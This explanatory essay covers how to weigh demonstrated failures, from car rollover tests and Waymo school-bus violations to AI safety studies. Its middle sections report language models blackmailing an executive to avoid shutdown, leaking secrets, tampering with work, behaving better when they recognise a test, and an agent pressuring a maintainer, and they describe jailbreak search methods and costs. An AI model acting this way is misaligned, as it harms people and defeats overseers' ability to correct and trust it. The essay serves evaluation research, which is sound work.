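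The case was settled in 2004 without reaching a jury. Consumers Union agreed not to mention the tests in advertising or fundraising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case*. A note on the online copy of Consumers Union's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2013) says the organization stands fully behind its testing, has retracted nothing and has paid Suzuki nothing. In the joint statement that ended the case, however, Consumers Union said it had never meant to imply that the Samurai rolls over easily in routine driving. The testers had shown that a driver could tip the car on their course. The lawsuit left open how often drivers would have to swerve like that, a question better answered from the crash record.

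A similar test in Sweden had a different outcome. In October 1997 the magazine *Teknikens Värld* drove the new Mercedes A-Class through its "moose test", in which a loaded car swerves out of its lane and back at about 60 km/h, as if to avoid an animal. The A-Class rolled over. Mercedes at first played down the result, but within weeks it stopped deliveries, changed the suspension and made electronic stability control standard. This system brakes individual wheels to keep a skidding car on course. Mercedes also modified the cars it had already sold.

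The A-Class had only just gone on sale, so there was no crash record to check the test against. The comparison with other cars mattered more, because ordinary cars routinely got through the same manoeuvre. Drivers with a full load of passengers also occasionally swerve around animals and children, and a rollover can kill the people in the car. The test proved that the A-Class, as sold, could roll over in an emergency that its rivals could handle. Mercedes decided to change the car, so nobody had to estimate how many rollovers would have followed otherwise.

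### Blackmail in a fictional company

Researchers who stage misbehaviour by language models face the same questions. The best-known demonstration is in *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study of 16 models from several developers. The researchers gave each model the role of Alex, an AI agent with access to all of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was having an affair and intended to shut the agent down that afternoon and replace it. In the main version, the researchers also instructed the agent to serve American interests, a goal the company was moving away from.

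The researchers did not instruct the models to blackmail anyone, but they deliberately closed off the alternatives. They wrote the emails to imply that colleagues had already tried and failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were unreachable, and that the people next in line for Kyle's job agreed with him. In a second scenario, the agent could leak confidential defence blueprints to a company that claimed to share the agent's goal. The table gives the results for six of the models, with 100 runs per model in each version.

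| Model | Blackmail, with a threat of replacement and a goal conflict | Blackmail, with a threat only | Leaking, with a goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 44% |

The study's strongest evidence is about which conditions are necessary. When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick, in one of 100 runs. Access to embarrassing emails alone was therefore not enough to cause blackmail. The necessary conditions also differed between models. Without the goal conflict, GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing almost entirely, while Claude Opus 4 hardly changed.

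Other changes to the conditions altered the rates without eliminating the behaviour. For Claude Opus 4, an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96 to 37 percent. Leaking fell less, from 96 to 75 percent, when the researchers forbade it in a version with both a threat and a goal conflict. They also tested the model with eight different goals, and it leaked in anywhere from 2 percent of runs, when the goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84 percent, when the goal was individual autonomy.

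The scenario's lack of ethical alternatives is its weakest match to real use. Anthropic writes that models generally preferred ethical means when they were available, so closing them off was probably close to a necessary condition for the harmful behavior. It also acknowledges that the prompts put all the important facts next to each other, which may have led the models to use the affair simply because it was there. In a real inbox, the two emails containing those facts would be among thousands of others.

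Zvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* cites a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the models' self-preservation depended on one line in their instructions. Walls did not find this reassuring, because many real instructions will be badly written. If an ordinary careless sentence can trigger the behaviour, the condition is common, though easy to remove.

### The objection from contrived settings

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The trainers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but did not check how often apt signs would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

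The group, from the UK AI Security Institute, sees similar habits in studies of whether AI systems secretly pursue their own goals. Its best example of a misleading anecdote is the story that GPT-4 decided to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser because the model couldn't.

Anthropic's blackmail study reported rates for every model, included control runs and published its code, so the charge that its evidence is anecdotal does not fit very well. Summerfield and colleagues have a better case when they object that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They argue that the study therefore shows models can produce such behaviour, but shows little about how often they would in a less contrived situation. They compare the model to an actor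 who plays a gangster on stage, since the performance does not show how he behaves at home.

They also suggest a control that the blackmail study lacked, in which researchers keep the structure of a conflict but change the story. For example, they could tell a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as it wavers between obeying and resisting a shutdown, the shutdown result reflects contradictory instructions and has little to do with survival. This control would be useful for shutdown experiments but works less well for blackmail, because threatening to expose someone's affair is harmful whatever the reason.

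Anthropic agrees that its exact scenarios are unlikely to occur, and in 2025 it knew of no such case in real use. But it argues that systems will run into similar situations more often as companies deploy more of them for more purposes. The argument is sound, since even a rare coincidence will happen somewhere among enough agents, but its strength depends on how rare the coincidence is, and Anthropic gives no estimate. The situations also have to be similar in the conditions that matter, including the absence of any decent alternative.

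Attackers could also create some of these conditions. In the leaking scenario, many of the models sent the blueprints without specific evidence that the request really came from a rival company, and a fraudster could already send a similar email.

By 2026, at least one related incident had occurred outside a test. According to Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, an autonomous AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, to pressure him into reversing his rejection of its contribution. The incident was milder than the blackmail scenario and doesn't show how often such behavior occurs, but it weakens the argument that agents pressure people only in scenarios researchers invent.

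### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty is that a language model may recognise a staged test and behave differently because of it. In a similar case, US regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

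Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4 behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested by telling it to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. In 500 runs of a blackmail scenario, the model stated that it was in a test 64.8 percent of the time and that the situation was real 21.4 percent of the time. It blackmailed in 6.5 percent of the runs it called a test and 55.1 percent of those it called real.

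These figures suggest that tests underestimate misbehaviour, but they don't prove it. The researchers did not assign the labels at random, and a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The overall blackmail rate would have been only about 30 percent even if the model had blackmailed in every run in which it reached no verdict. Without the added notice, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in at least 86 percent of runs under a threat of replacement. Raising the possibility of a test therefore removed most of the behaviour, which means that the original rates depended on the model not considering that possibility.

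Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

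Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because the models learn from the question what to look for. This limit holds only if the models answer honestly. The real transcripts came from public sources and may differ from any one developer's traffic.

Studies disagree about how often models that recognise a test change their behaviour because of it. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which models that said they were being tested refused more requests and received inflated safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which such statements made little difference to behaviour.

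Researchers can get closer to the cause by altering the model's internal activity. In the blackmail scenario, Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals associated with words such as "fake" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *No Space Like J-Space*. Blackmail rose from 0 to about 7 percent, Lynch and colleagues report. Recognising the test therefore accounted for part of the model's perfect score, but apparently not most of it. Its share is uncertain because suppressing those signals may leave some recognition intact or disturb the model in other ways.

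Recognition can also distort a staged failure in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that nobody in the simulation can be harmed. In one 2026 scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with its work more often than any other model, and it also most often said it might be in a test. It tampered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it said so and in 4 of the other 8. That is too few runs to show whether recognition made any difference.

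Some evaluators have declined to draw conclusions when a model often recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic chose not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail scenarios because the model so often said that they were tests, according to a passage that Willison reproduces. An outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another model for a similar reason, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Discarding only the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. In the June 2026 documentation for its Mythos 5 model, Anthropic describes the rates of this awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

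Building tests out of real work is more promising. When the UK AI Security Institute ran tasks from real use through its testing software, models could not reliably tell the test runs from the original records. Testers could start from such a task and change one condition at a time, which would also show what the failure depends on. However, the institute's safety scenarios were still somewhat recognisable as tests, probably because a situation that gives a model an incentive to do serious harm is itself unusual.

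## Counting the search that came before the failure

A failure can be genuine, repeatable and realistic and still be weak evidence about a system's overall safety, because the audience usually sees only the attempt that worked. Suppose 1,000 people each send a chatbot 20 forbidden requests, and each request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. On average, two of the 20,000 requests succeed, and the chance of at least one success is about 86 percent. Whoever gets a harmful answer posts a screenshot, but nobody posts the refusals. A reader who sees only the screenshot can't tell this chatbot from one that gives harmful answers half the time.

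Driving demonstrations also involve a search, though a less visible one, because the testers choose which hazard to stage and where. The Dawn Project's founder has mentioned dozens of tests besides the one in Austin. If the campaign had first tried 30 other hazards and the car had handled them all, the failure to stop for a school bus would still be real, but it would be poor evidence that the software handles hazards badly in general.

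Expert red teams search much harder, and they nearly always find something. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) records universal jailbreaks for every system the institute had tested. According to *Adam Gleave*, AI Frontiers' profile of the chief executive of FAR.AI, the Berkeley research nonprofit has found them in models from all the frontier developers. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts getting a chatbot to explain how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused their direct requests and complied only after a program had sent it thousands of prompts.

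If experts break every model they test, breaking another one has a likelihood ratio close to 1. How long they had to search and how much the jailbreak unlocks are more informative.

### Expert hours per jailbreak

The UK institute measures search effort as the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if the forbidden information it extracts is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's red team, adds comparisons between kinds of request and between developers.

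| Comparison | Less resistant | More resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |

The first row is the institute's widely quoted 40-fold difference. This figure is imprecise because the institute reports only one search per model, and the time a search takes is partly luck. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, however long the search has already lasted. If two models were equally difficult, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first in about one pair out of 41. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but a true ratio of 10 or 100 would fit the two times quite well.

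The two searches also differed because the expert broke the first model with a publicly known attack, and spent most of the ten minutes looking it up and applying it, whereas the second model required a new attack. On the other hand, the institute's team had probably improved in the months between, in which case the ratio understates the progress in safeguards. Davies calls the time to break a model "a pretty rough metric".

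Public accounts of the same model can seem to contradict each other because a model is harder to break on some kinds of request than on others. A developer may build extra safeguards against biological misuse and correctly report that the model resists attacks there. Within hours of the launch, someone may post a toxic answer from the same model on social media, which is also a real failure. A tester's claim that they broke a model in ten minutes means little unless they name the kind of request.

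Readers also can't infer a model's resistance to attack from its capability. The institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attack in a public competition and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). It attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort developers put into them.

In May 2026, The New York Times reported that the institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That figure can't simply extend the earlier series, because the search concerned hacking and the newspaper doesn't specify whether the jailbreak was universal.

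All these times are for experts. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. But those hours go into first discovering the attack, and anyone who obtains the finished prompt avoids nearly all of them.

### The price of a jailbreak in dollars

FAR.AI expresses search effort as an amount of money. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) began with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The researchers tried all 1,500 on each model, using harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

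They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any one domain. Testing every candidate on every request would have been impractical, so they first tried each one on eight requests per domain. Candidates that succeeded on at least half moved on to 24 different requests, and those that succeeded on at least half of these were tested on all 72.

The researchers tested the four newest models by mid-July 2026, and the results differed widely. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the lower limit on cost for the two strongest.

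| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert candidates | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Skill made a large difference. About 6 percent of the random candidates worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2 and 46 percent. The dollar figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's software but no judgement about what to try. Timm and colleagues therefore recommend using the prices to rank models and warn against using them to estimate what an attacker without the software would pay.

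A zero on the leaderboard means that nobody found a universal jailbreak by this method at this price. One could still exist, and FAR.AI succeeded against every developer by other methods. If the 1,000 random candidates are a fair sample and none work, the 95 percent upper bound on the share that would work is 0.3 percent. But the techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still work within that bound. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which cost more to run but can be particularly effective against well-defended models.

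The grading probably made the counts too low. When the researchers compared their automatic grader with human verdicts on 600 answers, it wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of the harmless ones and missed 23.6 percent of the harmful ones. If it missed the same share throughout, a jailbreak counted as working on 75 percent of requests would actually have worked on about 98 percent. But the counts may also include jailbreaks that produce instructions that don't work, because the researchers checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct.

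### Reading one red-team report line by line

Claude Fable 5 has a zero on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but another report from the same year gives a headline count of 620 harmful answers from it. In that report, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an attacking AI model to test Fable 5 and an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests. The headline count for Opus 4.8 was 1,315. A later revision added Fable 5.1, with 1,282.

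The requests cover ten categories, including malware, the sexual exploitation of children, insults, copyright infringement and medical advice. Each harmful answer adds one to the total, although some can be much more serious than others.

Franco used four families of attack that differ in how much they search. In a branching search, the attacking model tries several versions of a prompt and develops the most promising. In repeated revision, it rewrites a prompt after each refusal. A one-shot attack rewrites the request once without seeing any reply, and a fixed template makes the same change to every request. The table gives the number of confirmed harmful answers and the number of attempts.

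| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.8%) |
| Repeated revision | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) | not run |
| One-shot | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.6%) |
| Fixed templates | 80 of 46,956 (0.2%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | not run |
| Total | 1,315 | 620 | 1,282 |

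Franco used six fixed templates as well as the other three families, so a single request can count up to nine times among the 620 harmful answers. The 7.9 percent obtained by dividing 620 by the 7,826 requests is therefore not the share of requests that Fable 5 answered harmfully. Dividing by all 66,374 attempts gives 0.9 percent, but this rate mostly reflects how many weak attacks Franco chose to include, because the fixed templates account for 71 percent of the attempts and almost never work.

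An "attempt" can also involve very different amounts of work. For a fixed template it means one prompt, but for repeated revision it means a whole search of up to 12 rounds in 8 parallel streams, or up to 96 prompts. But most successful searches were short, and about half of the successes in branching searches against Fable 5 came at the first step.

The totals for the three models don't cover the same tests either. Repeated revision reached only 27 of the 55 subcategories for Fable 5, because a software fault stopped it, and 38 for Opus 4.8. Franco therefore bases the main comparison on the two families that all three models faced in full, with 15,652 attempts each. Their rates on those families are 5.8 percent for Opus 4.8, 2.7 percent for Fable 5 and 8.2 percent for Fable 5.1.

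#### How Franco judged success

An automatic scorer first flagged answers that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged answers, and Franco counted those that at least four judges rated harmful. The panel removed many false alarms, rejecting about 85 percent of the answers flagged for Opus 4.8 under repeated revision. But the counts leave out any harmful answers the scorer missed, so they are lower bounds in that respect. Franco read a small sample by hand and found no systematic errors, but nobody has checked the verdicts on a large scale.

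The measured rate depends heavily on how many votes are required. Fable 5's rate in the main comparison would be 4.5 percent if one vote were enough and 0.8 percent if the verdict had to be unanimous. Fable 5 has the lowest rate of the three under every rule, but the order of the other two changes. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest if three or more are required.

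Blank replies also affect the ranking. Fable 5 returned some text in 56 percent of attempts, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that drew a reply, branching search succeeded at almost the same rate against both, 9.7 and 10.1 percent. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to this attack was a refusal to engage. The rate among replies is useful for studying how the model behaves once it starts answering, but a blank reply gives an attacker nothing, so the rate over all attempts better measures how often an attack succeeds.

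The poor result for Fable 5.1 is less certain than it looks in the table, because Franco attacked it with a newer model than the one used on Fable 5. Franco argues that the change can't explain the whole difference, partly because the gap between the two under branching search is "exactly zero" among attempts that drew a reply. That argument fails, because the report's own table gives 9.7 and 12.1 percent. A better argument is that Fable 5.1 resisted branching searches on child safety more often than Fable 5 did, which a stronger attacker would not cause. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco has not done so.

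#### Why the totals are not rates in ordinary use

Franco warns that at "millions of interactions per day", success rates of this size amount to a steady stream of harmful outputs. This warning applies a rate measured on attacked requests to all conversations. Every test request was deliberately harmful, and an attacking program pursued each one, whereas most people who use a chatbot aren't seeking forbidden content. The mix of requests came from a list of harm types, not from real traffic. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring that a developer may add to a public service. The total number of harmful answers also depends on the length of the list, since a tester who doubled the number of similar requests would expect twice as many harmful answers.

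The rates are more useful for predicting what a determined attacker would achieve. Someone who ran the same branching search against Fable 5 could expect a harmful answer for about one request in 20, averaged over these categories.

That is consistent with the zero on FAR.AI's leaderboard. Franco's attacker could tailor each prompt to a single request and needed only one success. Timm and colleagues tested whether one prepared jailbreak would work on three-quarters of a domain's requests, in domains that developers defend heavily. Fable 5 also did well on hacking in Franco's tests, where branching search produced only four confirmed harmful answers. Its weakest subcategory was misinformation. Together, the two reports suggest that attackers with modest resources could extract scattered harmful answers from Fable 5, but not its most dangerous knowledge in bulk.

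### Why success rates from different reports rarely compare

Repeated tries raise the chance of at least one success, so a fair comparison gives every attack the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* describes a study in which a new attack scored 89 percent and an older one 31 percent. The new attack drew 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the older attack got a single answer, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

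With enough tries, an attacker may not need a jailbreak at all. In an experiment from the same paper, researchers sent the 160 supposedly harmful prompts, some of them harmless, to the older open model Llama 2 7B. They used no jailbreak, set a high temperature and tried each prompt 50 times. They got at least one successful answer for 83 percent of the prompts. In an earlier study that also allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88 percent on that model. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but repetition could account for most of that jailbreak's apparent success.

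Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. They sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B. With one try each, none succeeded according to any of their three judges. With 100 tries each, the share of requests that succeeded at least once was 50, 80 or 100 percent, depending on the judge. By the researchers' own informal reading, it was 42 percent.

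In another test, the researchers compared two attacks on a second small model. The first attack led by 64 to 32 percent under the original settings. When they limited both attacks to five answers per request, the second led by 66 to 16 percent. This change also reduced the number of starting points for the first attack's search, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The result still shows that the ranking of attacks can change with the budget.

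The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested one attack on 150 combinations of request and model, and its success rate was 96.0, 62.7 or 2.7 percent depending on the judge. The attack ranked first of eight under two judges and last under the third. The judge that gave 96.0 percent counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely restated the request.

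Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because its error rates may differ between them. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a report can expect to measure is

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. On the first system's answers, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the measured success rate is 46 percent. On the second system's answers, it has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the measured success rate is 60 percent. The second system looks considerably less safe, although the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both.

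Readers can check for this problem if a report gives the grader's errors separately for each system, as Timm and colleagues do. Their grader missed 24.7 percent of the harmful answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0 percent of those from Grok 4.3, the predecessor of Grok 4.5. Error rates this similar could not produce the large gaps on the leaderboard.

Comparisons within one report are usually safer than comparisons between reports, since the requests, budget and judge are more likely to match. The UK institute's seven hours, FAR.AI's $58 and Franco's 5 percent cannot be converted into a common unit. FAR.AI and the institute also define "universal" differently. FAR.AI requires success on 75 percent of a domain's requests, while the institute requires answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's.

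### What a report must state about its search

A log of individual runs lets somebody else repeat a failure. To judge how much searching came before it, readers also need five items:

1. **Attempts.** The report should give the number of attempts and define one attempt, which might be a single prompt, a whole search or a drive past one bus.
2. **Budget.** This includes hours, money, the limit on answers per request, and the testers' skill, tools and access to the system. Nguyen and colleagues recommend showing how success grows with the number of tries, and giving plain requests the same number of tries for comparison.
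3. **Stopping rule.** Testers who stop at the first success and divide one by the number of tries will overstate the failure rate on average. If the true rate is 1 percent, the average of such estimates is about 4.7 percent. A fixed number of tries, chosen in advance, avoids this.
4. **Failed attempts.** Besides refusals and passed runs, these include methods the testers abandoned and other systems they tried without success.
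5. **Judge and version.** Besides naming the versions of the judge and the system under test, the report should give the judge's error rates on each system.

Most of this fits in a sentence or two. For Fable 5, Franco could have written: "We ran one branching search, three levels deep, for each of 7,826 harmful requests. At least four of our five judge models confirmed a harmful answer in 393 searches, and the other 7,433 produced none that we could confirm."

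## Estimating harm from how often the conditions arise

A system can fail a thousand times and hurt nobody, or fail once and kill someone, so even a complete count of failures is not an estimate of harm. To get one, an analyst multiplies three numbers:

$$\text{expected injuries per week} = \text{exposure} \times \text{conditional failure rate} \times \text{chance that a failure injures someone}$$

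An analyst can estimate exposure, or how often the conditions arise, from vehicle logs, traffic counts or timetables, such as a school district's record of when and where its buses stop. The conditional failure rate, or how often the system fails under those conditions, can come from staged tests if the testers vary the set-up, or from dividing the number of failures on the road by the number of times the conditions arose. Crash records give the chance of injury for familiar failures, such as running a red light. For an unfamiliar failure, the best available evidence may be impact speeds from tests with a dummy. Different organisations usually hold the three numbers, and often one of the three has never been measured.

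An analyst therefore has to work with ranges. Suppose about 40 slow walkers use a shop's automatic door each week, the door closes on 10 percent of them, and 1 percent of those it closes on are injured. The expected harm is 40 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.04 injuries a week, or about two a year. But all three inputs are guesses. The first two could each be half or twice the estimate, and the chance of injury could be a fifth of the estimate or five times as high.

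Multiplying the three lowest values gives 0.002 injuries a week, and multiplying the three highest gives 0.8. That 400-fold range is too pessimistic about the shop's guesses, because all three are unlikely to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each number is uncertain by a factor *f* either way, the product is uncertain by a factor of roughly

$$F = \exp\sqrt{(\ln f_1)^2 + (\ln f_2)^2 + (\ln f_3)^2}$$

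For factors of 2, 2 and 5, *F* is about 6.6, which gives a range of 0.006 to 0.26 injuries a week. Most of this uncertainty comes from the factor of 5. If the shop filmed the door until it knew exactly how many slow walkers came and how often the door closed on them, *F* would fall only to 5. The shop would narrow the range more by finding out how often the door hurts the people it closes on.

### The fault in Waymo's software

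One real case is the driverless taxis that passed stopped school buses in 2025. In September the Atlanta television station WXIA aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car came from a side street, stopped, crossed in front of the bus near students who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the extended stop arm. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

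NHTSA had one video and no report of an injury, but it also knew that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Based on that mileage and its discussions with the company, NHTSA judged the likelihood of similar earlier incidents to be "high" and opened an investigation on 17 October.

Between 19 August and 14 November, cameras on the Austin Independent School District's buses caught Waymo's cars passing stopped buses 19 times (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*). The district had cameras on all 519 of its buses (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Software flags possible violations, staff at the camera company BusPatrol filter them, and the district's police decide which deserve a citation (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught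 illegally passing school buses*). Reporters saw children in six of the videos they reviewed (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). In one incident, a car waited while a student crossed in front of it, then drove on before the student had left the road.

Waymo explained the cause in a filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, identified the behaviour in October and installed a correction between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled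 the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of no collisions.

Waymo attributed twelve citations to this fault, the earliest from 25 September. The district had counted 19 violations, the first of them before the release existed, so the other seven may have had a different cause. The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos, many of which show cars that did not visibly stop or even slow down. The discrepancy affects any forecast of harm, because if a second fault caused the other seven violations, correcting the one Waymo described would prevent at most 12 of every 19. The cameras recorded further violations after the update.

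### A count without a denominator

The bus cameras recorded failures as they happened in traffic, which The Dawn Project's staged Tesla test in Austin could not do. But the district's 19 citations don't show how many times Waymo's cars waited properly for a stopped bus.

The closest public figure comes from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who said its cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States" (Education Week, 2026). He didn't define an encounter or give a number for Austin. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles in five metropolitan areas, according to Community Impact, and outside estimates of its Austin fleet range from just over 100 to about 200, or 4 to 8 percent of the total. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 10,000 and Austin's share of encounters matches its share of the fleet, the cars there had roughly 80 to 800 encounters a week.

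The table shows what 19 violations in 12.4 weeks would mean at four levels of exposure. The lowest level allows for the fact that many of Peña's encounters may have involved buses that were moving or had their lights off. The intervals cover only chance variation in the count, which could easily have been as low as 12 or as high as 29 with the same underlying rate.

| Encounters with stopped buses in Austin, per week | Estimated conditional failure rate | 95% interval |
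|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.1% | 3.1–8.0% |
| 80 | 1.9% | 1.2–3.0% |
| 250 | 0.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| 800 | 0.2% | 0.1–0.3% |

The estimate differs by a factor of about 27 between the top and bottom rows, while chance variation within any row changes it by a factor of less than three. Waymo could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing one number.

Failures would be difficult to find by staging even at the highest of these rates. If a Waymo failed in 5.1 percent of encounters with a bus parked in front of it, a tester who staged eight encounters would have had a 34 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. At 0.2 percent, the chance would have been under 2 percent. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two cars. Seeing no failures there would have been weak evidence against failures this rare, unless the testers already knew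 which details of an encounter triggered them.

School bus cameras record violations only in the places that install them. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* attributes the predominance of reports from Austin to the automated cameras on its buses, while reports from Atlanta depend on somebody catching a violation as it happens. BusPatrol estimates that about a tenth of US school buses have such cameras, so a city that reports no violations may just not be monitoring for them.

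### Comparison with Austin's human drivers

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses. By the time NewsNation reported Waymo's 19 citations, the district had mailed more than 6,700 since August. At one stop in January 2026, six vehicles passed the same bus, and only one was a Waymo, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

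Waymo's share of the citations was thus about 0.28 percent. Comparing its failure rate with everybody else's doesn't require the number of encounters, only Waymo's share of them. If Waymo's cars also made up 0.28 percent of the vehicles that met stopped buses, they failed as often as everybody else. If they made up 0.1 percent, they failed 2.8 times as often, and if they made up 0.5 percent, they failed a little over half as often.

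Two writers estimate Waymo's violation rate from the number of cars. Koopman divides 24 violations, the total by mid-January, by about 200 Waymos to get 12 percent, compared with roughly 1 percent for human drivers. An opinion piece in School Transportation News, *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, uses a fleet of just over 100 Waymos and all 2.1 million vehicles in greater Austin, and concludes that Waymos were 65 times worse. That figure is probably much too high, because many of the 2.1 million vehicles rarely enter the school district, where the cameras are.

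Both comparisons also treat a taxi that works all day as equal to a car that is parked most of the day. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 vehicles work out to 1,000 miles a week per Waymo. A private car driven 12,000 miles a year covers about 230 miles a week. Correcting for this 4.3-fold difference reduces Koopman's ratio from 12 to about 3, and the other from 65 to about 15. The correction may be too generous to Waymo, because commuters do much of their driving when school buses are out.

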